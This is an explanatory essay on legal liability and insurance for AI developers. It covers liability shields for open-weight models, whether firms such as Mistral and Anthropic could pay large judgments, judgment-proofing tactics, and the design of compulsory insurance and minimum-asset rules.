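A liability shield is a law that protects a group of defendants from certain lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, gives some reasons for shielding AI companies in general. Juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible, and companies may be unable to buy insurance against such verdicts. The richest companies could bear the risk themselves, but smaller competitors might not. This concern is stronger for a developer that gives its model away, because it has no sales revenue to cover legal costs.

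Supporters of a shield can also argue that openness benefits many people who pay the developer nothing. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which Choi quotes, took a similar view of ordinary software. It would hold companies, but not the open-source developers whose code they had used, responsible for insecure products. Victims could then still sue a business, but there may be no business to sue when a criminal downloads a model and uses it directly.

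A liability shield that covered only open releases would reward developers for choosing the riskier form. In the example, a developer under a negligence rule must spend 69.3 on care if it hosts the model, but with a shield it could publish the weights at no cost. It would therefore publish even if publishing were otherwise worth up to 69.3 less to it than hosting. Publishing costs society 80.7 more than hosting, before counting the benefits of openness.

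Ball proposes that government-authorized private bodies certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect a developer from tort suits over misuse by its customers. But he acknowledges that developers of open models often can't monitor their use or guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, and he says the solution is unclear. Few open releases would qualify if certification required monitoring and lasting safeguards. Without those requirements, certification would have to depend mainly on the developer's testing and its decision to publish.

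In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues that open-source AI should meet the same legal and ethical standards as proprietary systems, with an exception only for genuine non-commercial research that satisfies strict conditions. The exception would sacrifice little deterrence, because the academics it protects have little money to pay damages anyway. In the example, the expected payment for a research group with assets of $5 million would never exceed $100,000.

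A safe harbor for research should depend on what the model can do, as well as on whether the developer had a commercial motive. If a university published a model that could help someone carry out a $10 billion attack, the expected harm would be the same as if a company had published it.

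## Which AI developers could not pay, and do firms in that position take less care?

Trout tested AI developers' ability to pay by asking whether a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt them. He chose that sum because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, and a company with several policies might have total coverage in the low tens of billions. He took no position on how much an AI disaster would cost.

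### The $20 billion test

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay. When Trout wrote in 2025, each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

He thought a $20 billion liability could well bankrupt many of the startups. Their main assets were algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which are hard to sell after a bankruptcy. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff could leave.

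Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, is a clear example of a developer that could not pay a very large judgment. Trout put its annual revenue at about $30 million and its valuation at about $6 billion. If someone bought the company at that price and all the money went to victims, they would receive 30 cents for each dollar of a $20 billion judgment. Mistral has probably grown since, but it would have to be much larger to pay the full amount.

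Trout was less sure about OpenAI. It had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost an estimated $5 billion, yet investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. He doubted that it had $20 billion in cash, so it would have depended on its investors, who might have put in more money or rushed to sell. OpenAI has grown a great deal since then, but outsiders still know much less about what it owns than about what Anthropic owns. Anthropic was the first leading model developer to list on Wall Street, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

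Trout considered Elon Musk's company xAI more likely than most startups to be able to pay damages, partly because it controlled a large supercomputer and partly because Musk had a fortune of about $374 billion. Musk's fortune is a weak reason, because shareholders normally lose only what they have invested, so he would have to choose to rescue the company. SpaceX, his rocket company, took over xAI in 2026 and raised $86 billion from its share sale that summer. Victims might be able to reach that money, depending on which company in the group had released the model.

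### Anthropic's money and its other creditors

Anthropic has far more money now than when Trout thought a $20 billion judgment might bankrupt it, though he also said it was the startup most likely to raise more money in time. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before selling shares to the public. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes its figures for June 30: $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion more from the share sale in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. These amounts total about $211 billion, leaving aside what it earned and spent in between, so a $20 billion judgment would take less than a tenth of its money.

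Anthropic's market value was much larger, about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, but victims can't collect that sum directly. The company could sell new shares to pay a judgment, though a disaster that required this would probably also frighten investors and lower the share price.

Revenue is a poor guide too, because a company may spend everything it earns. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). (Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion looks alarming, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Investors held notes that could convert into shares, and these became more valuable as the company did.)

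Anthropic has also committed to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, under agreements it mostly can't cancel, according to The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi. A New York Times count of its commitments, cited by The Indian Express, reached $807 billion, but that included agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

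These commitments can make a developer judgment-proof for a sum smaller than the cash it holds, because victims in a bankruptcy usually have to share what is left with other unsecured creditors. Suppose victims won $200 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's $211 billion, and the judgment bankrupted the company. If cloud suppliers could claim the full $450 billion, creditors would receive about 32 cents on the dollar, and victims would collect about $65 billion. The suppliers could probably resell much of the capacity, which would reduce their claims and leave more for victims.

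### What insurance would add

Developers seldom disclose how much insurance they have. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. $300 million is 1.5% of $20 billion.

According to Trout, developers practically need commercial general liability and cyber insurance to do business with large companies. A general liability policy might pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injured someone. A cyber policy might occasionally pay if a developer's carelessness made a data breach worse. Few policies mention AI, so an insurer could argue that it never agreed to cover such harm. But courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, and brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the small AI accidents seen so far.

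Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI from their policies. Trout cites a growing number of these exclusions. In late 2025, for example, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, planned new exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If most insurers adopted such wording, developers could lose cover even for small accidents.

Existing insurance policies already provide little cover for catastrophes. Trout says they almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A large cyberattack on a power grid could fall under both the war and infrastructure exclusions. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single wrongful act, however many people sue. In his example, a company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, and the insurer pays at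 most $5 million in total.

Anthropic's prospectus similarly warns that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It calls insurance for AI risks a new and developing market, and says the company may be unable to buy some kinds of cover on reasonable terms or at all (IT Masters Mag, *IPO de Anthropic*, 2026). It lists misuses including malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and says misuse in biology could do even greater harm (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic has tried and failed to buy insurance. But Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also thinks the economy is largely uninsured against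 such catastrophes.

### Who could pay for what

Two disasters unrelated to AI give an idea of how large the losses from misuse could be. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017 and did more than $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion, including the value of lives lost. A court would not award damages for all of that $16 trillion, but even a small part of it would far exceed the losses from any cyberattack so far.

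| Harm | Mistral, on 2025 figures | Anthropic, late 2026 | Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (NotPetya) | Could not pay | Could pay | Could pay |
| $20 billion (Trout's test) | Could not pay | Could pay | Could pay |
| $1 trillion | Could not pay | Could not pay from its own funds | Would probably have to raise money from investors |
| $16 trillion (Covid-19 in the US) | Could not pay | Could not pay | Could not pay |

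The last row would be the same for any company. The pandemic estimate is about three times Apple's market value, which Gulf News put at $5.1 trillion. It is also about 15 times the combined surplus of all American property and liability insurers, which Trout puts at $1.1 trillion.

The harm in the running example is $10 billion, about as much as NotPetya caused. Anthropic and the big technology companies could pay for it in full. The example's judgment-proof developers, with $5 billion or less, are more like the smaller startups, some of which publish their models' weights.

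### How firms put their assets out of reach

A company partly chooses what assets it holds. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, argue that firms facing liability will arrange their finances so that victims can collect little, and that competition pushes them to do so.

One way a firm can shield its assets from victims' claims is to borrow against everything it owns. A secured lender has first claim on particular assets if the borrower fails, and victims get only what remains. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s. Their most valuable asset was the medallion, a permit worth about $275,000, and many had borrowed so much against it that victims gained little by seizing it. Large fleets also divided themselves into companies with two or three medallions each. One permanently disabled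 man settled for $132,000 after a jury had awarded him $3.2 million.

Che and Spier explain the effect with an invented taxi business. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 in cash. There is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the loan is secured, the lender takes the medallion after an accident and the victim gets the $200. The lender can't lose, so it charges no interest. If the victim is paid first, he takes all $500 and the lender gets nothing, so the lender charges about 11%. The entrepreneur's expected profit is $180 with the secured loan and $150 when the victim is paid first, and the $30 difference comes at the victim's expense.

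The secured loan also gives the entrepreneur a stronger reason to drive carefully. Because she pays no interest, she has $200 to lose in an accident instead of $167. But Che and Spier show that she would borrow more than $300. She could borrow $500 against the medallion and the earnings, pay herself the extra $200 and have nothing left to lose in an accident.

An AI developer could borrow against its chips, code and model weights, or sell them to a separate company and rent them back. The legal scholar Schwarcz pointed out that a sale by itself doesn't put assets out of victims' reach, because victims can claim the cash the firm receives. The sale protects the firm's assets only if the firm then gets rid of the cash, for example by paying dividends.

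Van 't Veld and colleagues use the same point to answer Beard's argument that judgment-proof firms get a discount on care. They say a firm run for its shareholders would pay them any spare money at once rather than leave it for victims to claim, so each dollar it spends on care costs the shareholders a full dollar. This reasoning also implies that a firm's assets may shrink as soon as it expects to be sued.

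Anthropic has not done this so far. It had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It rents much of its computing power, so victims couldn't seize that, but developers have ordinary business reasons for renting. A fast-growing company also needs its cash to buy more computing power. A mature company with fewer uses for its cash may be more tempted to pay it out.

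The other common method is to move the dangerous work into a small company. Ringleb and Wiggins found in 1990 that the number of small corporations in the United States had grown by 20% between 1967 and 1980. According to Che and Spier's summary, Ringleb and Wiggins argued that large corporations had closed risky operations and hired small firms to do the work.

In 1990, Congress effectively removed the limits on liability for oil spills. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed, and a Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until it arrived, for at least ten cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, according to figures that van ’t Veld and colleagues cite. The new law can't explain the whole increase, because most of those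 years came before it. A 2002 study by Brooks found that greater liability instead led oil companies to bring more of the work in-house, perhaps because they needed to control how carefully it was done.

A small company could hardly afford to train a frontier model alone, but releasing one is cheap. A large developer could therefore give a finished model to a subsidiary with few employees and almost no money, and let the subsidiary publish the weights. To collect from the parent, victims would first have to show that it had been careless in training the model or in handing it over, or that the subsidiary was a sham, in which case courts sometimes hold the parent liable.

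### Do firms that can't pay take less care?

The taxi and tanker cases show that firms try to avoid paying, but they are weaker evidence on whether those firms are also more dangerous. Accidents involving New York taxis and hired cars rose by 41% in the 1990s, but Che and Spier don't show that the owners' borrowing caused the rise. Better evidence comes from legal changes that altered how much some firms stood to lose.

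Judson Boomhower studied one such change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, a 2019 article on oil and gas producers in Texas. Bankrupt producers can leave leaking wells for the state to clean up. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring producers to post a bond, which works much like insurance, and Boomhower compared their behavior before and after. Roughly one producer in twenty left the industry almost immediately. Small firms produced less, and their environmental results improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

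The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts this result. Small firms had been producing too much and taking too little care, and they changed when they could no longer leave others to pay. But part of the improvement may have come from scrutiny by the companies that sell the bonds, rather than from the money at stake, because those companies choose their customers and set the price.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that plants' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where their parent companies gained protection from liability for cleanup costs. The protection came from *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. Courts in some parts of the country had already protected parents in this way, while others had held them liable more readily, so Akey and Appel could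 compare plants whose parents gained protection with plants whose parents gained little. The plants with newly protected parents were not producing more, but they seem to have invested less in equipment that reduces pollution.

An increase of 5% to 9% is modest, but the ruling also changed incentives only modestly, since the plants could still lose their own assets and still had to obey environmental regulations. The result is especially useful here because the study examined care and activity separately and found that care fell.

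In a 2011 article on underground fuel tanks, Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther argued that the threat of a penalty after a leak does little to influence small owners, who can go bankrupt instead of paying. Tank maintenance rules don't solve the problem if the government has too few inspectors to enforce them. The article is better evidence of why incentives fail in an industry of small firms than of how large the effect is.

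The Texas result probably applies best to small AI developers and to poorly funded subsidiaries of larger companies. It gives no reason to think that a company with $200 billion will neglect a risk of losing $10 billion. But the emissions study suggests that even a large company takes less care when it can leave the liability with a subsidiary.

Two differences make it hard to draw firmer conclusions about AI from these industries. First, chemical plants release pollutants every year and oil wells leak fairly often, so managers can see what they save by cutting corners and what it may cost them. A developer that skips a safety test may see no consequence for years. The effect of limited assets could therefore be larger for AI, because developers get no regular reminder of the risk, or smaller, because managers who never think about a distant lawsuit don't respond to its size either. Second,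 nobody has a yearly measure of how carefully AI developers guard against misuse, so a researcher who wanted to repeat the Texas study for AI would have little data to work with.

### Is competition a bigger problem than limited assets?

Trout expected to find that limited assets were the main reason AI developers take too little care, as both he and Weil had argued before. He concluded instead that competition distorts the largest developers' behavior more. He thinks neither Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, nor Musk would act very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident.

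Competition affects some kinds of safety more than others. A developer that stops its chatbot from inventing facts will win customers, so competition encourages that work. Preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, and it takes time and money that the developer could spend on a better model. Safety research also tends to help competitors, who can copy the results without paying for them.

The running example shows how this differs from a lack of assets. A developer with $10 billion has spent $34.7 million on care, and spending another $34.7 million would reduce expected harm by $50 million. But suppose that any care beyond the first $34.7 million delays the release, and that the developer loses $50 million in profit to a competitor as a result. Society loses nothing if the competitor gains the same amount and its model is equally safe. But the extra care now costs the developer $84.7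 million and saves it only $50 million in expected damages. Under strict liability it therefore stops early, at $34.7 million, even though it could pay every victim in full.

A negligence rule works better here, as long as careless developers must pay for all the harm. If this developer stops early, it expects to pay $100 million in damages on top of the $34.7 million it spends on care. Taking due care costs it $119.3 million, including the lost profit, so it complies. But competition and limited assets make each other worse. Competition raises the assets at which complying is worthwhile from about $3.7 billion to about $8.5 billion, so a developer with $5 billion would comply without a race but choose to be negligent in one.

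Van 't Veld and colleagues argue that a firm that can't pay for the accidents it causes has lower expected costs than one that can, which gives small firms an advantage in a competitive industry. Holding every firm liable may then draw more small firms into the dangerous business. In AI, the enormous cost of training a frontier model works against this, but many small companies can afford to modify and republish a model that someone else has trained.

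Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks includes news reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said the field should give safety research more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included work on biased AI, about as many wanted it to have more priority, but fewer wanted "much more."

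This supports his claim that the neglect exists, but it doesn't show that competition causes it. A company that ignores any damages beyond its assets would also spend too little on preventing catastrophes while taking good care of its paying customers. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare rich and poor developers facing the same competition, or the same developer before and after it became rich.

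Anthropic comes close to providing the second comparison. It now has enough money to pay for a very large disaster, and it delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express. After the share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects, though Delaware law does not let victims sue to enforce that duty. However, thezvi reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow down much unless its competitors do too, and that it expects to lose to them if it fails to automate the development of its own models. If that reading is right, the company still feels pressure to keep up with competitors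 despite having more than $200 billion.

Trout's ranking also depends on the size of the harm. The largest developers can pay for $20 billion in harm, so limited assets can't explain much of what they do. But he chose that sum because insurers could cover it. Misuse of a model might do far more damage, and at $1 trillion even Anthropic would be judgment-proof.

The running example gives a rough idea of how large a harm must be before a developer's inability to pay in full reduces its care. Suppose Anthropic had $211 billion to lose, faced no other creditors and could reduce the risk at the same cost as the developer in the example. Under a negligence rule that made it pay for all the harm, it would take due care as long as the harm was below about $574 billion. For a harm of $1 trillion, it would spend about $222 million on care instead of the best level of $300 million, leaving expected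 harm at $237 million instead of $50 million. For a harm of $16 trillion, expected harm would be $3.8 billion, about 76 times what it would be with the best level of care.

These figures leave out the company's future profits and depend on the shape of the example's risk curve. But they suggest that Trout is right about large developers only for losses up to some hundreds of billions of dollars. For larger losses, limited assets may distort developers' care as much as competition does, and $20 billion of insurance would cover only a small part of the loss.

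## Can compulsory insurance or minimum assets close the gap?

If a developer has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause, the law can require it to buy liability insurance, or forbid it to release a model until it holds enough assets of its own. Most American states already require car owners to carry insurance, and some firms must show that they have assets or insurance before they may transport hazardous waste. Either requirement would help victims collect, but would less clearly make developers more careful.

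### Why a judgment-proof developer doesn't insure

A developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. If he bought full coverage, 70% of his premium would go toward the $70,000 that he couldn't have paid anyway.

The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. Without insurance, a developer with assets of 5,000 (in millions of dollars, as before) expects to spend 34.7 on care and 50 on damages, or 84.7 in total. With full cover from an insurer that could observe its care, it would spend 69.3 on care and 50 on the premium, or 119.3 in total. Victims would be better off by 50, because half of their expected losses go unpaid without insurance. But the developer would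 be worse off by 34.6, so it doesn't buy the cover.

Shavell proves that a risk-neutral injurer in this position never insures. A risk-averse one insures only if its assets exceed a certain level. Under negligence, neither insures, because an injurer that wants to avoid paying damages can do so more cheaply by taking due care. (If courts make mistakes about who was careless, a risk-averse injurer may still want cover.)

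### What compulsory cover does to care

Suppose the law requires every developer to insure against the full harm of 10,000. If the insurer can observe care, it charges a premium of p(x) × 10,000, which falls whenever the developer reduces the risk. The developer then minimizes x + p(x)L, the total cost to society, so it takes the best level of care. It also makes the right decision about release because it bears the whole cost.

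If the insurer can't observe how much care the developer takes, the premium can't depend on it. The insured developer loses nothing from an attack, so it spends nothing on care. The insurer expects this and charges 200. Expected harm is then twice what it would be without insurance, when the developer would spend 34.7 on care. Taking less care because someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard.

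Even this kind of insurance can prevent bad releases. Without insurance, the developer with 5,000 in assets goes ahead with a release worth 100 to it, and society loses 34.7. Compulsory cover would cost the developer 200, so it would decline to release. If the release is worth 250 to the developer, it goes ahead with or without insurance, but society gains only 50 with insurance, compared with 115.3 without.

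Studies of car insurance fit this theory fairly well. Trout cites a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers became insured. He also cites more recent work by Jin and Vasserman on drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30% safer.

### Insuring only the shortfall

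*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) examines the more usual rule for compulsory insurance, which lets an injurer count its own assets toward the required amount and insure only the rest. Under this rule, the developer with 5,000 would need slightly more than 5,000 of cover, and an attack would still cost it everything it had left after paying the premium.

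This nearly removes the moral hazard in the example. The premium is about 51, so the developer has 4,949 to lose instead of 5,000, and its care falls only from 34.7 to 34.1.

| Cover for a strictly liable developer with assets of 5,000 | Premium | Care | Expected harm | Total cost the developer expects to bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.7 | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Full, insurer observes care | 50.0 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 119.3 |
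| Full, insurer can't observe care | 200.0 | 0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Shortfall only, insurer can't observe care | 51.0 | 34.1 | 101.0 | 135.2 |

A developer with assets of 500 takes no care without insurance, so even full cover can't make it less careful. Insuring only the shortfall doesn't make it more careful, but does make it take into account almost the whole cost of a release. It pays a premium of about 194 and releases the model only if doing so is worth at least 200 to it.

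The rule works only if the developer keeps its assets. If it bought insurance for the top 5,000 and then paid its own 5,000 to shareholders, it would again have nothing to lose, and victims would be left 5,000 short.

### Minimum assets

A minimum asset requirement creates no moral hazard, because nobody takes over the developer's losses. But it excludes firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the actual harm. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of harm, but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude an owner who was willing and able to pay $100,000. In the running example, a minimum of 10,000 would exclude the developer with 5,000, even though its assets are 100 times the premium of 50.

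In his 2005 article, Shavell proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm. For example, a developer with assets of 7,500 takes nearly the right amount of care, and its release costs society 121.6, only 2.3 more than the lowest possible cost. Excluding this developer would prevent some slightly harmful releases, which are worth between 104.9 and 121.6 to the developer. But it would also prevent every release worth more than 121.6, and those releases benefit society.

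Shavell also proves that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement, since it makes injurers more careful as well as more selective. If insurers can't observe care, either requirement may be better.

His main model assumes that some people can't afford the premium even though their activity is worth more than the harm it causes. He thinks this matters less for firms, because they can borrow against future profits. But a developer that gives its weights away may have no future profits to borrow against. Suppose a university has 40 to spend and wants to publish an AI model worth 500 to the public. It couldn't pay a premium of 50 unless a donor or the government helped.

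### What could an insurer observe?

Shavell expects insurers to reward precautions they can check easily, such as safety devices, but not those that are hard to check, such as how well a nuclear plant's operators are trained. For a hosted model, an insurer could check whether the developer filters requests, verifies its users and keeps logs. It could also hire people to attack the model, and raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy if they succeeded too easily. It would have more trouble finding out whether the developer's own testers had tried hard, or whether managers had ignored a warning.

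For an open model, the insurer could test the finished weights before release and have someone try to strip out the safeguards. This is in one way easier than testing a hosted model, which may change the week after the test. But the insurer has little leverage after publication, because raising the premium the following year won't affect the copies people already have.

An annual policy may also lapse while people are still using the model. Trout says insurers struggle with harm that appears long after its cause, partly because the policyholder may no longer exist. A useful mandate for open weights would therefore need to make the developer pay at release for cover lasting many years.

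Moral hazard may matter less for open weights, however. In the earlier example where safeguards could affect only a fifth of the risk, the best level of care was zero. An insurer that couldn't observe care would charge 200, the expected harm with no care. The developer would then publish only if publication was worth more than 200 to it, as would a strictly liable developer that could pay in full. Under a negligence rule, the premium would be close to zero unless courts treated publication itself as careless.

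Insurance also passes on only the liability that victims can enforce. If they have a 20% chance of winning, an insurer with full information would charge a careless developer 40, and the developer would still take no care. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, similarly said that insurance will probably not make companies internalize their costs unless it is backed by liability.

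### Trout's mandate

Trout compares two designs for an AI insurance mandate. The worse one would require many developers and business users to buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for this business, collect data on small accidents and exclude catastrophes wherever they could. The largest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

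He prefers a narrow mandate for the few frontier developers. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and insurers couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating, and captive insurers wouldn't qualify.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of roughly 6% to 10% of the coverage limit. He thinks insurers probably wouldn't sell cover above $500 million. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to cover the risk jointly, which Trout expects would cost more and prevent less harm.

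A mutual insurer returns any surplus to its members, so they benefit when it prevents losses. It could borrow engineers from the developers, who have most of the relevant expertise. It would probably be the only insurer in its market, so it could fund safety research without the risk that a competitor would use the results to win its customers.

The amount of cover would matter most to developers with limited assets. Suppose the developer with 5,000 in assets bought about 2,000 of insurance, raising the total at stake to 7,000. If the insurer could observe care and charged a fair premium, the developer would spend 51.5 on care instead of 34.7, and expected harm would fall from 100 to 71.4. The fair premium would be only about 14, but a premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit would be 120 to 200, enough to stop many worthwhile releases.

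For Anthropic, which has more than $200 billion, another $2 billion at stake would make almost no difference. Shavell's theory gives no reason to insure a company that can pay in full. Trout wants to insure such companies because he thinks competition and overconfidence distort their decisions, and that an outside insurer would pay more attention to rare disasters. This is also why he would not let them meet the mandate just by holding enough money. His case for insuring rich developers therefore depends on how well the insurer inspects them. (Trout's employer, which insures AI, didn't fund his research.)

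The insurer gains nothing from reducing the part of a loss that exceeds the policy limit. If the limit is $2 billion, the insurer pays the same amount whether an attack does $2 billion of damage or $200 billion. It has reason to make such an attack less likely, but no reason to pay for precautions that would only reduce the damage from $200 billion to $50 billion.

Trout also wants strict liability that falls on the developer alone. He warns that under negligence, an insurer with a monopoly could reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's safety standards low, or spend its money on helping developers win lawsuits. Strict liability gives the insurer less opportunity to do either. The main disadvantage of applying strict liability to judgment-proof developers is that they take less care than under negligence, but this problem disappears if they are fully insured and the insurer can observe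 their care.

Trout presents the mandate as a proposal. California has chosen a different approach. Its governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made some AI companies liable for harm caused by their models. The law he signed the next year, SB 53, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53 doesn't focus on liability for harm and caps financial penalties at $1 million.

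US state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to an April 2026 news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Compulsory insurance would achieve little if the same regulators let insurers exclude the risks it was meant to cover.

### The nuclear precedent

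Trout models the mandate on nuclear power. Private insurers offered no cover for power plants in the industry's early days, and governments had to intervene. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for radiological damage to the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). Each operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers.

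Countries that have joined the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, also use layers of coverage. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists these as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member countries together. The total of €1.5 billion would cover only a small part of the $10 billion harm in the running example.

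A limit on liability makes insurance cheaper but affects care in the same way limited assets do. Trout accepts that a limit could create moral hazard, but expects the effect to be small if the limit is high, because beyond a certain point larger damages probably don't lead to much more care. In the example, raising the limit from 7,500 to 10,000 would still reduce expected harm by a quarter, from 66.7 to 50.

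The most encouraging part of the precedent is how closely nuclear insurers monitor the plants. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers liability, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what the engineers find. But a power plant stays in one place and under its operator's control for decades, so its closest equivalent in AI is a hosted model rather than a released one.

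### Could insurers price the risk?

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurance would make AI developers safer. They base their argument in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) on cyber insurance. According to Trout's account of their research, cyber insurers set prices mainly by a customer's size and industry because they struggle to tell how secure a particular company is. Insurers have also sometimes increased the risk of harm by hiring lawyers who bury damning information after an attack. If AI insurers did the same, victims could find it even harder to trace an attack to a model.

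Trout replies that insurers can influence care without adjusting the price. Many cyber insurers won't cover a company unless its staff need a second proof of identity, such as a code, to log in. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against known attacks. Crude prices might still discourage excessive releases, even if they did little to improve care. This reply is convincing for precautions that an inspector can check against a list, but weaker for a new model, since nobody may yet know which precautions to list.

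Cyber insurers have been fairly good at predicting their total losses. In 2017, they paid out only 32.4% of their premiums despite the NotPetya attack. But less than a third of NotPetya's damage, about $3 billion, was insured, and Trout acknowledges that exclusions helped keep cyber insurance profitable. He finds that insurers price a risk reasonably well once they have recognized it, but can suffer ruinous losses from risks they never considered, such as terrorism before 2001. He also concedes that deliberate misuse is harder for them than accidents, because criminals change their methods.

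Poor information may also make careful developers subsidize careless ones. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, gives the example of two developers in the same price category, only one of which tests its models rigorously and releases them in stages. If both pay the same premium, the careful one pays too much and the other too little. The memo still concludes that insurance improves incentives for developers with little capital.

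Insurers normally rely on customers suffering losses at different times. According to the memo, thousands of businesses may use the same version of a model, so a single fault could harm them all at once. A new way around safeguards might also work on several developers' models. If an insurer collected 50 from each of 20 developers, one attack that did 10,000 of damage would cost it ten times what it had collected. Two attacks at once would probably bankrupt the insurer, making it judgment-proof too.

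Developers could get more cover from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and receive regular payments unless a defined disaster occurs. Regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover. The money would be available when victims needed it. However, investors would have to judge the risk with no more data than insurers have.

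Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, objects to strict liability because of the cost of insurance. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If AI companies also insure against the same injuries, the public pays twice for the same protection, partly through higher prices. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld 2026) argues that people could be worse off under strict liability even if it reduced accidents. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries to a company's own customers. It is weaker for misuse, because health insurance wouldn't compensate a hospital for stolen records, and many victims never buy anything from the developer. But compensation through the courts is expensive. Shavell cites a 2002 industry study that found victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

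### Government as the insurer

Private insurance can't cover the largest disasters. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover them instead. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power used and the estimated risk of disaster. Because developers would pay before anything went wrong, the fee could encourage care even if a disaster were too large for anyone, even the government, to compensate the victims.

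American nuclear operators once paid fees for a similar government guarantee. Each fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so operating more safely did not reduce it. A fee based only on computing power would have the same defect. In the running example, every developer would pay 200, so the fee would give none of them a reason to take care.

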